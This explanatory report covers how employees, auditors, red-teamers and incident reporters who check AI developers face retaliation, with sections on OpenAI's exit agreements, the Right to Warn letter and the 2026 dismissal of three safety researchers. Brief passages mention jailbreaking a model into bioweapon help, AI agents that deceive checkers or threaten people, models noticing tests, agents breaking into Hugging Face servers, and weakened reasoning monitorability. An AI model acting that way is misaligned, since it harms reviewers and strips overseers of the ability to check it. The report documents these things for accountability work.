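# Protecting the humans in AI accountability chains from retaliation and pressure

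## The people who check AI developers, and how they can be pressured

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build and test the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and largely decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release. Governments, courts, customers and journalists can hold a company to account only for what they know. Much of that knowledge reaches them through a few people: employees with concerns, outside specialists whom the company gives access, researchers who deliberately break the product, and people who record its failures. An accountability chain is the series of people who pass on a fact about an AI system, from the person who discovers it to someone able to act on it. Each of these people has a job, contract, account or reputation that someone else can take away or damage. Employment law, financial auditing, aviation and criminal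 justice faced this problem long before AI companies did, and the people now designing protections for those who check AI developers borrow from these fields.

### One finding, four people

A hypothetical case, adapted from an example in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, shows who checks AI developers. A tester works at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models. Laws define these companies mostly by training compute and revenue. She finds that an unreleased model gives very effective help with making a biological weapon after a little jailbreaking, which means wording requests to get around the model's refusals. Her managers decide to release the model anyway.

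If the tester takes this to a regulator, she becomes a whistleblower, an insider who discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. The company can stop her well before that by moving her to another project or dismissing her. Its internal reporting line may also lead to people with a stake in the answer. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes OpenAI's channels as running through its legal team, the same lawyers who would have to respond on the company's behalf. She may never use the internal line. Many of the current and former insiders interviewed for *Call on AI companies*, an appeal to developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, did not know, understand or trust the internal systems.

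Before release, the company also brings in an auditor, an outside person or body that examines a developer or its models and reports a judgement. (An auditor that mainly tests models is called an evaluator.) This auditor has ten days, works with an earlier version of the model and cannot see the tester's results. Its contract lets the company read the report before anyone else does, and the auditor wants to be hired again next year.

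After the model goes on sale, a red-teamer, someone who attacks an AI system to find and report its flaws, opens an ordinary account and gets the model to produce the same instructions. This breaks the terms of use, so the company can close the account or have its lawyers send a letter.

Some months later, an engineer at another firm, which runs a chatbot built on the model, sees in the logs that a customer got most of the way to a usable recipe before a filter activated. If he files a report, he becomes an incident reporter, meaning someone who reports a failure or near miss, whether or not anyone did wrong. But he also sees that his own team had switched the filter off the day before. His employer can blame him for the lapse, and he might decide not to file even if nobody pressures him.

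The regulator may hear from all four or from none, and they are poor substitutes for one another. Of the four, only the tester knew before the release and can say that the company knew too.

### Why outsiders need them

That asymmetry also exists in the real industry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. Its proposed remedies match the roles above: protection for whistleblowers, a safe harbor for outside evaluators, and a system for reporting harmful events after release. A safe harbor is a promise or law that good-faith testing within stated rules will not lead to lawsuits, prosecution or loss of an account.

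Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest for outsiders to check. Outside red-teamers can't open accounts to test them, and there are no customers to report incidents, so only employees and any auditors the company admits can examine them. Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who wrote a paper with researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that in many instances "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

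The quality of a developer's safety testing is also hard to see from outside. In April 2025, anonymous insiders told journalists that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. The account appears in a collection of cases that the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, compiled from public sources. AIWI did not ask the companies to confirm the cases. If the account is right, users could not have discovered this by using the product.

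Trade secrecy law gives companies a further reason to keep such facts secret. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites this law and the opacity of AI systems as reasons to rely more on whistleblowers. Other industries also depend on insiders. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that at least 90% of the whistleblowers they studied worked for the organisation they reported. They also cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which counted 62% of its whistleblowers as insiders.

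### Retaliation, pressure and the chilling effect

Retaliation is harm done to a person because they reported, tested, audited or refused something. Lukasz Krupski reported safety concerns at Tesla after helping to prevent an incident. According to AIWI, he was then put under surveillance and sanctioned. He brought two legal cases and won both, received about £10,000, and remains out of work.

Pressure is the use of threats, inducements or control over access to try to change what a person will find or say. It can come before the person has reported anything. The Information reported that when AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one of the companies, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

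A chilling effect is silence among people who were not punished themselves but saw someone else punished. Suppose the invented company dismisses its tester, and a colleague who is writing up a similar finding deletes the draft. Nobody has threatened the colleague, so there is nothing to contest in court, and researchers probably couldn't count the case.

Whether an action against an employee counts as retaliation depends on the employer's motive, which the parties usually dispute. Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* that OpenAI dismissed three employees. They say the company was punishing them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information. The legal tests for whistleblower claims exist largely to distinguish honest reasons from pretexts, which are stated reasons that hide the real ones.

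Developers have the most ways to apply pressure. They can dismiss an employee, withhold shares, cut off an evaluator's access, close a red-teamer's account or sue. They can also try to find the source of a leak. AIWI lists a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees could have seen leaked information.

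Contract terms are the easiest form of pressure for a developer to apply, because they can work without anyone enforcing them. Google DeepMind had staff sign a lifelong non-disparagement clause, a term that forbids a person to criticise a company even with information already public. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned in October 2026 over Google's cloud contract with Israel, had accepted the risk of being fired but not the risk of being sued, she told Breese (2026) in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) repeats a *Washington Post* quotation from another member of staff, who thought the clause might well be unenforceable and that its purpose was "to basically intimidate people". LawAI says more generally that confidentiality agreements can powerfully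 deter whistleblowers even when a court might refuse to uphold them.

Google says that it does not hold former staff to the clause and that new hires now sign different terms, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). In early November an executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. Researchers still want the old agreements rewritten. They have a point, since a promise not to enforce a term leaves it in the contract.

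Users of AI systems and strangers can use cruder means, such as harassing someone, publishing their home address, or threatening violence. Employment law does little about these because the person making the threat is not the employer. AI agents, which are systems that take actions by themselves such as sending messages or publishing text, are a third source of pressure. An agent can attack a reviewer's reputation in public, deceive the person checking its work, or threaten to reveal a secret, possibly without being asked to by its operator, meaning whoever set it up and runs it.

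### How often people who report are punished

No one has a good figure for AI companies. The closest study is by Beri and Baker, who designed it to inform an AI whistleblower programme but used cases from outside AI. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a Washington nonprofit. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers spent roughly 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews and press reports. Where information was missing, they gave a range, with the lower end counting every unknown case as a no and the upper end counting it as a yes.

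| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career benefited | 17–30% |

Three of the four people known to have received death threats worked for private companies. The ranges account only for missing information. With a sample of 30, the headline figure also has a sampling error of about 17 or 18 percentage points either way. A worse problem, which Beri and Baker acknowledge, is that their lists contain famous people whose disclosures reached the public. This could bias the rate upward, because brutal treatment helps make a case famous, or downward, because people whose employers silence them early never get onto a list.

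Large workforce surveys avoid the fame problem but have other limitations. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US nonprofit, asked employees in 42 countries about misconduct at work. Among those who had reported misconduct, the median share across countries who said they had suffered retaliation was 46% (ECI, 2023). This measures retaliation as employees perceive it, and some of their employers would dispute their accounts. Rates also vary widely by country. In an older round of ECI's research, carried in PR Newswire's *Global Workplace Survey*, they ranged from 29% in China to 74% in India.

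In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 16% of employees said they had faced retaliation or seen someone else suffer for reporting, as did four in ten board members. The 16% conflicts less with ECI's 46% than it seems to. ECI's figure is a share of people who had reported something, while EY's appears to be a share of all employees, most of whom may never have seen a report made. ECI's figure is therefore the relevant one for someone deciding whether to report. One in two seems a fair rough estimate of the chance of retaliation, though the true chance could be well above or below that.

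It is also common for employees to stay silent about misconduct. Gallup found that 40% of employees who know of unethical conduct report it (Wetherell and Pendell, *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior*). Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on 1.2 million responses from 98 companies, puts the share at half. According to the employment law firm Outten & Golden, 59% of respondents who would not report misconduct named fear of retaliation as a reason.

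There is little survey evidence on AI staff. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports the most quoted result, from the marketing agency Movchan. Movchan found that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% named fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing shares. The headline overstates the result, because the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than the staff of frontier developers. The reasons are more interesting than the 82% figure because both concern what a person could lose beyond the job itself.

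AIWI worked with Coventry University to design an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey includes questions about barriers to speaking up, as well as trivia questions that only insiders should be able to answer. AIWI intends to publish a report on the results.

### When speaking is worth it: an illustrative calculation

A simple model helps in comparing protections. A person speaks if the expected benefit of speaking exceeds the probability of punishment times its cost:

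B > p × C

The dollar figures here are invented. Suppose the tester would give up $300,000 to see the danger dealt with, and thinks a report has a 40% chance of achieving that. Then B is $120,000. She puts p at 50%, in line with the surveys. Dismissal would cost her $600,000 in salary, shares and future prospects, so p × C is $300,000, which exceeds B, and she stays silent. Even if she were certain the regulator would act, B would rise only to $300,000, the break-even point.

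| Measure | Term it changes | p × C | Against B = $120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% × $600,000 = $300,000 | silent |
| Anonymity | p falls to 15% | 15% × $600,000 = $90,000 | speaks |
| Compensation of $400,000 | C falls to $200,000 | 50% × $200,000 = $100,000 | speaks |
| Deterrence of the employer | p falls to 10% | 10% × $600,000 = $60,000 | speaks |

Anonymity protects her only if the company fails to identify her. The 15% chance of punishment in the table assumes a 30% chance that the company identifies her and a 50% chance that it punishes her if it does. The break-even chance of exposure is 40%, above which she stays silent. Of the four people in Beri and Baker's sample who sought anonymity, two lost it, and tools for tracing leaks make exposure more likely. Anonymity can also reduce B. If the regulator cannot question her and the chance of action drops to 25%, B falls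 to $75,000 and she again stays silent.

Compensation has to be likely as well as large. With an even chance of winning the $400,000, her expected loss if punished is $400,000. That makes p × C $200,000, so she keeps quiet. The whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg argued in *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that people will stay silent unless the law gives them a way to recover what they lose. They faulted California's AI law for not expressly providing one.

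A reward raises B, on the other side of the inequality. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanctions their tips produce, and Beri and Baker want AI whistleblowers to receive at least as much. But awards are rare. In fiscal year 2024 the SEC received about 24,980 tips and made awards to 47 people, roughly one for every 530 tips. A documented report from an insider should have a much better chance than the average tip, but few people could count on an award when planning their finances.

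Deterrence leaves the employee's identity known but reduces what her employer can expect to gain from retaliating. If dismissing her is worth $1 million to the company, and one in four such dismissals leads to a penalty, the penalty must exceed $4 million to make retaliation unprofitable on average.

People do not decide by this calculation alone, if they use it at all. At least 87% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had a moral motive, and several factors besides punishment weighed against speaking, including loss of standing with colleagues (47–77% of cases) and doubt that anyone would act (40–83%). Still, the model explains the chilling effect rather well, because it depends on each person's own estimate of p. A colleague with the same stakes as the tester might have put p at 15% and been ready to speak. After watching the dismissal, the colleague puts it at 50%, so the company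 has silenced both of them.

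## OpenAI's exit agreements and the call for a right to warn

Until May 2024, few people outside OpenAI knew what the company asked departing staff to sign. That month Jan Leike, who had jointly led its team for controlling future AI systems, announced his departure with just the words "I resigned." In the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, Piper (2024) offered a reason why former staff said so little: they had to accept a lifelong ban on criticising OpenAI or risk losing shares they had already earned.

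### How the exit papers worked

The threat was powerful because of how OpenAI pays its staff. They often receive most of their expected pay as equity in the company, which becomes theirs over time as it vests. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock market, so holders have to wait for the company to arrange an occasional sale, called a tender offer, before they can turn their shares into money.

The papers that staff signed on joining required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested equity. A general release usually means only that each side gives up legal claims against the other, so new staff had little reason to object.

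The document they received on leaving went much further. It banned disparaging statements about OpenAI, with no end date, and required the signer to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever". *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post co-written by the researcher Adam Scholl, reproduces clauses that made anyone who broke these promises liable for all the damage OpenAI might suffer. OpenAI offered no new money in exchange, and the signer only kept equity that had already vested.

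Vox then obtained hundreds of pages of documents and emails that show how OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, although OpenAI's own separation letter allowed 60. One departing employee asked for another week to review them, and a representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. OpenAI told another, who asked for two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people gave in. When one man refused and went to a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and said instead that he would be ineligible for future tender offers, which could have left him with shares worth millions on paper and no way to sell them.

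Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it, so the ban on criticism was hidden from everyone who had not signed. Outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who never criticised OpenAI had no complaints or had signed the agreement, and a signer could not explain that a contract prevented an answer. New recruits could not learn from those who had left what they would one day have to sign.

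Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI until April 2024, could talk about the exit agreement because he had refused to sign it. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity he expected to forfeit at about 85% of his family's net worth, or $1.7–2 million by press estimates. He confirmed his refusal in an online comment on 11 May, six days before Piper's article. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so refusing preserved only his freedom to give his opinion and to discuss facts that were already public.

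It is uncertain how many people the agreements silenced. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people may have signed them, some of whom had moved to jobs evaluating or regulating AI. Its reading of the contract was probably too broad in places. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a clause against "interference" only barred departing employees from taking OpenAI's business relationships, not from doing anything that might harm the company. Another former employee, who had signed, replied that fear of financial penalties had never affected their decisions. In their view, ordinary confidentiality agreements, the developers' informal power over colleagues and collaborators, and researchers' wish to seem neutral discouraged criticism more.

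That is one person's account of their own motives, but the point about confidentiality seems right. Whatever an employee saw inside the company is already confidential, so removing a non-disparagement clause lets them share their opinions but not most of the evidence.

### What OpenAI withdrew

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after the first article. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

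The documents make Altman's denial hard to accept at face value. In April 2023 he had signed incorporation papers for the company that holds the equity. These let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion", and decide who could take part in tender offers. Altman may have signed without reading every clause, but when Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer. The fact that the company never carried out the threat is a weak defence, because it had no need to while people kept signing.

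In a 23 May memo to former staff, reported by NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI promised not to cancel their vested equity whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, so its terms covered Kokotajlo too. OpenAI also said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones, unless the clause also bound the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described this as releasing "a majority" of past employees.

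The wording of the emails varied. In some, OpenAI said it did not intend to enforce the agreement. In others, it lifted the bans on criticising the company and recruiting its employees but left the secrecy term in place. One person who received the narrower version realised they could not announce their release because they were still forbidden to reveal that the agreement existed. They asked for permission to disclose it and got it.

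Only five people had publicly confirmed their release when Scholl and his co-author counted. That is weak evidence that OpenAI held anything back, because most people have no reason to announce it, and Piper, who was in touch with many former staff, was confident that the company had retracted the contract widely. OpenAI's assurances about tender offers left a bigger gap. The company said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", but it did not promise this would hold regardless of what they said. In August 2024 Altman said that the company had voided its right to cancel vested equity, but one company's promise does not stop others from writing similar contracts, and legislators have since turned to statutes that void such terms.

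### The complaint to the SEC

By July 2024, one or more current or former employees had also complained to the SEC. Their lawyer, Kohn (2024), said in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that the agreements clearly violated the Dodd-Frank Act, which established the SEC's whistleblower programme. The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids anyone from impeding direct communication with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation.

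A contract's wording alone can break this rule. In their letter to the SEC's chair, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the agency. They also alleged that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and had to waive the financial awards Congress created for whistleblowers.

Portland Press Herald (2024) reported OpenAI's reply that its policy protected the right to go to any government agency and that it had already voided the clauses. Under the SEC's precedents, voiding them would not necessarily have prevented sanctions. In its first case of this kind, in 2015, the agency sanctioned the contractor KBR even though KBR had agreed to correct its wording. The SEC still brings such cases. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) reports that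 the retailer Foot Locker settled one over separation agreements that let former staff take part in investigations but barred them from receiving any award.

Senator Chuck Grassley also took up the complaint and asked OpenAI for its revised agreements, for every request by an employee to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, and for details of any SEC investigation (Grassley, 2024). His staff had asked for records twice in July without receiving them.

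AIWI found no public disclosure of SEC action on the complaint, but this does not clear OpenAI, since the agency normally investigates in private. Even a successful case would have had a narrow effect, because the rule protects only reports about securities violations. The tester in the earlier hypothetical could use it if, for example, her company had misled investors about the dangerous model, but she would have nothing to report to the SEC if the release was reckless yet legal.

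### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to AI developers. Kokotajlo and Hilton signed by name, as did Neel Nanda, who still worked at Google DeepMind. All four signatories then employed at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

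The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law was of little use to them because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
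3. It will support open criticism, including in public, so long as trade secrets are appropriately protected.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The main objection is to publishing confidential information. An employee who goes public may give away trade secrets that a rival can use, or technical detail that helps someone build a weapon. A single employee with poor judgement could do this, and nobody can undo the release. In introducing its current reporting policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Citing national security, it says that revealing trade secrets remains prohibited except where the law protects the disclosure.

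In reply, the letter says that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that they should try an adequate anonymous process first once one exists. Until then, it says, they should remain free to go to the public. This answers much of the objection, since a warning rarely needs to include the secret itself. The hypothetical tester could tell a newspaper that the model gives effective help with a biological weapon and leave out the instructions, which only a regulator would need to see.

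An employee and her managers are likely to disagree about whether a process is adequate or has failed, and the letter does not settle who decides. It also has no separate rule for dangerous technical detail. Disclosing such detail to a confidential recipient with the power to investigate would be safer than giving it to any newspaper, but a company cannot create such a recipient by signing a list of principles.

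The letter describes no particular incident, and some readers wanted more specifics. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that most OpenAI employees seemed content and that jobs there were still highly sought after. The signatories could fairly answer that confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving examples. The public therefore can't judge either side, which is a reason to prefer the second principle to the fourth.

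OpenAI responded that it agreed rigorous debate was important, and pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened in April 2024. The hotline covers part of the second principle by letting employees report inside the company, but the letter also asked for routes to regulators and an independent body.

### Terms and reporting policies at other developers

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, also had non-disparagement clauses in its standard severance agreements. In July 2024, after people began discussing them, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic had been removing the clauses since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, a point OpenAI's narrower emails had left open. People leaving Anthropic probably also had less to lose than those leaving OpenAI, since severance is ordinarily extra pay on departure, whereas OpenAI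 had threatened equity that people already owned.

Companies have been slow to publish their internal reporting policies. When the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) surveyed them, Google answered that its code of conduct was public and that several internal policies covered whistleblowing. AIWI does not count that as publishing a policy. The table shows the situation in January 2026. The scores are from the institute's AI Safety Index, and companies score higher if they state publicly that confidentiality and non-disparagement terms cannot block safety reports.

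| Developer | Internal reporting policy | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published October 2024, expanded January 2026 | 7 |
| Anthropic | Partly published December 2025 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | Unpublished or only in fragments | 7 |
| Meta | Unpublished or only in fragments | 0 |
| xAI | Unpublished or only in fragments | 0 |

A score of this kind is weak evidence of what staff have signed. Months after Google received a score of 7, Sofia Liguori and others publicly objected to Google DeepMind's lifelong clause.

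AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive among frontier companies. Under the policy, staff may report to outside authorities without telling the company first (OpenAI, 2026). The compliance team now runs the anonymous hotline and can pass a safety concern to senior leadership or a board committee. But the policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct, which is close to what OpenAI accused the three safety employees it dismissed in 2026 of doing.

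It also treats safety concerns differently from misconduct. A misconduct report can lead to a formal investigation, but for a safety concern the compliance team mainly checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If the hypothetical tester used this channel, she might learn that the right managers had seen her results and had properly decided to release the model anyway. This is reasonable for honest disagreements within a company, but it gives her no independent judgement on whether the managers were wrong.

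Anthropic's published policy is narrower. It covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling more capable models, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published. Reports go to the executive in charge of the scaling policy, or to the company's president if they concern that executive. Anthropic promises internal and external reviews of how well the system works, and outside research partners and evaluators seem able to use it. AIWI credits the company with publishing without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That may be a little generous, since California had passed a law with whistleblower provisions three months earlier and AIWI had been campaigning since July.

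Reporting internally still carries a risk. AIWI cites SEC figures in which 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, as had the people in 95% of documented retaliation cases. The second figure overstates the risk of internal channels, because an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it does not know about. But a company often learns whom it could punish when an employee reports internally under her own name.

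### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X on 8 September 2026. He was a researcher on the pretraining team, which handles the first main stage of training a model, and had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI (Huamani, 2026). He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He also called on other staff to rethink their work.

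By the next day his announcement had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still held equity in OpenAI, a competitor, though he criticized both companies. Unlike the loss Kokotajlo faced, Coxon's did not require Anthropic to threaten or take anything, because unvested equity normally lapses when someone leaves.

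Coxon could speak freely about his fears and describe in general terms what working with the models was like, such as their ability to detect when they were being tested. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what the pressure to race would lead companies to do later. His account therefore gave Anthropic no specific allegation to answer and regulators no incident to investigate, and its clearest result was attention.

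Testimony to a legislature can achieve somewhat more, because legislators can ask questions and request documents, though a public hearing is a poor place to disclose a confidential test result. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer who signed the Right to Warn letter, told the US Senate in September 2024 that companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe. Under OpenAI's current policy, staff may report to Congress and other named authorities.

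An employee can report that result to an official who can demand the rest of the file. If the report's content and recipient both meet a statute's conditions, it is a protected disclosure, and the law forbids her employer to punish her for it. If that protection works, she keeps her job and can see whether the company fixes the problem. Someone who resigns loses access on the last day, usually remains bound by confidentiality, and has no dismissal to challenge in court. But a statute protects only disclosures about the subjects it lists. Coxon warned about the direction of a whole industry and alleged no violation, so there may have been no official to whom he could make a protected disclosure.

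## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

About three weeks after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic by choice, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, while the three say they did their jobs in the way the company then expected. The evidence that had come out by the end of October is not enough to decide between the two accounts, though it does suggest which documents would settle the question.

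Much of their work concerned how well people can tell what an AI model is doing. Before joining OpenAI, the three had started a cross-industry paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, meaning how well a person can spot trouble by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Their open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describes their work at the company. Korbak looked for the cause of a drop in monitorability in OpenAI's Astra models. He was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate how its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Balesni worked on the same investigation and was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Wang co-led the programme for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough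 to use. She also coined the term "pacing", later popularised by a petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed.

### From a press article to three dismissals

The events leading to the dismissals seem to have started on 1 September 2026, when The Information published an article about a technique behind Astra. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal report, the technique improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. During September, its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the team found disappearing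 messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research.

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. Its original article named nobody, and it later added the three names from anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) collects his account and those of the other two researchers.

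In their letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, the three asked the company to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the organisation, preserve the monitorability of its models, and clarify how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI replied the next morning that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

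Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had already said that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats sent Sam Altman 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

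California's attorney general, unlike individual members of Congress, can compel a company to answer. The attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI around the time of the dismissals, but as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. The law may not help the three researchers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), knew of no statute that protects disclosures to private safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

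### The accusations, one by one

OpenAI's public statements are general. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations, but did not give specific reasons. The specific accusations became public through press reports and, to a surprising extent, through the accused themselves.

| Accusation | Where it comes from | The researchers' answer | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
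| Improper contact with outside safety groups | Korbak, who says OpenAI told him so orally; press reports about the Signal chats | The contact was part of their jobs, and they gave no confidential information to outsiders | Reports that the chats existed, but not what they contained |
| Wang opened an executive's email | Wang, who says OpenAI gave her this reason | OpenAI had given her access, and she opened the email by accident | Her account only |
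| Leaking Astra's design to The Information | Press reports of what OpenAI suspected | They were not the source and do not know who was | No evidence that they were the source |
| Sharing a board-level memo | Rumours that the three say were circulating | OpenAI never raised it with them, and it rests on a mistaken assumption | Nothing |

The accusation about contact with outsiders is the hardest to judge. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and the letter describes policies for the Hugging Face investigation as still "being developed in real time". OpenAI has not linked the dismissals to METR or to the investigation. Balesni says he consulted his managers throughout and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. If he shared edited internal materials, the dispute narrows to whether he removed enough and who had the authority to decide. Bloomberg reported that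 at least some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a security team would care about.

Disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle because neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show what a deleted message said. Many people who care about privacy routinely use the setting, so using it is weak evidence of wrongdoing. But an employee who discusses work this way gives up the best proof of innocence. Greenblatt could say what he received, though OpenAI might not regard him as a neutral witness.

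Records could settle the email question fairly quickly. Wang says that OpenAI gave her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and that she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT did not. Her messages and the executive's then appeared in a single inbox. She says she clicked on a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI should have her request to IT, her report to the executive and a log of what she opened. Dismissing her solely for opening one email would be very harsh, but her explanation fails if the log shows weeks of reading.

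The three say they had no reason to leak to The Information because its article undermined their work on getting companies to limit unmonitorable designs. This is plausible but not conclusive, since someone alarmed by such a design could also want the public to know about it. OpenAI does not accuse them of being the source in any of its quoted statements. Nobody has said publicly what was in the memo or who received it, so it cannot yet be assessed.

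### Why a real breach may settle little

Even if OpenAI proved that all three had broken a written rule, it would still be unclear why it dismissed them. The breach might be the whole reason, or a pretext for removing people who irritated the company. It might also be a real offence for which a less troublesome employee would have received a warning, in which case both sides would be partly right.

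Safety staff are unusually exposed to this problem because they handle sensitive information and have to talk to outsiders. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every hundred conversations with an outsider breaks a rule, perhaps because somebody mentions an unreleased project's name. An engineer who has five such conversations in a year has about a 5% chance of at least one breach, while a safety researcher who has a hundred has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A company that wants to dismiss the researcher and looks hard enough will probably find a genuine violation. But a company that enforced its rules fairly would also catch safety researchers more often than engineers, so the fact that all three people dismissed worked on safety is weaker evidence of retaliation than it first appears.

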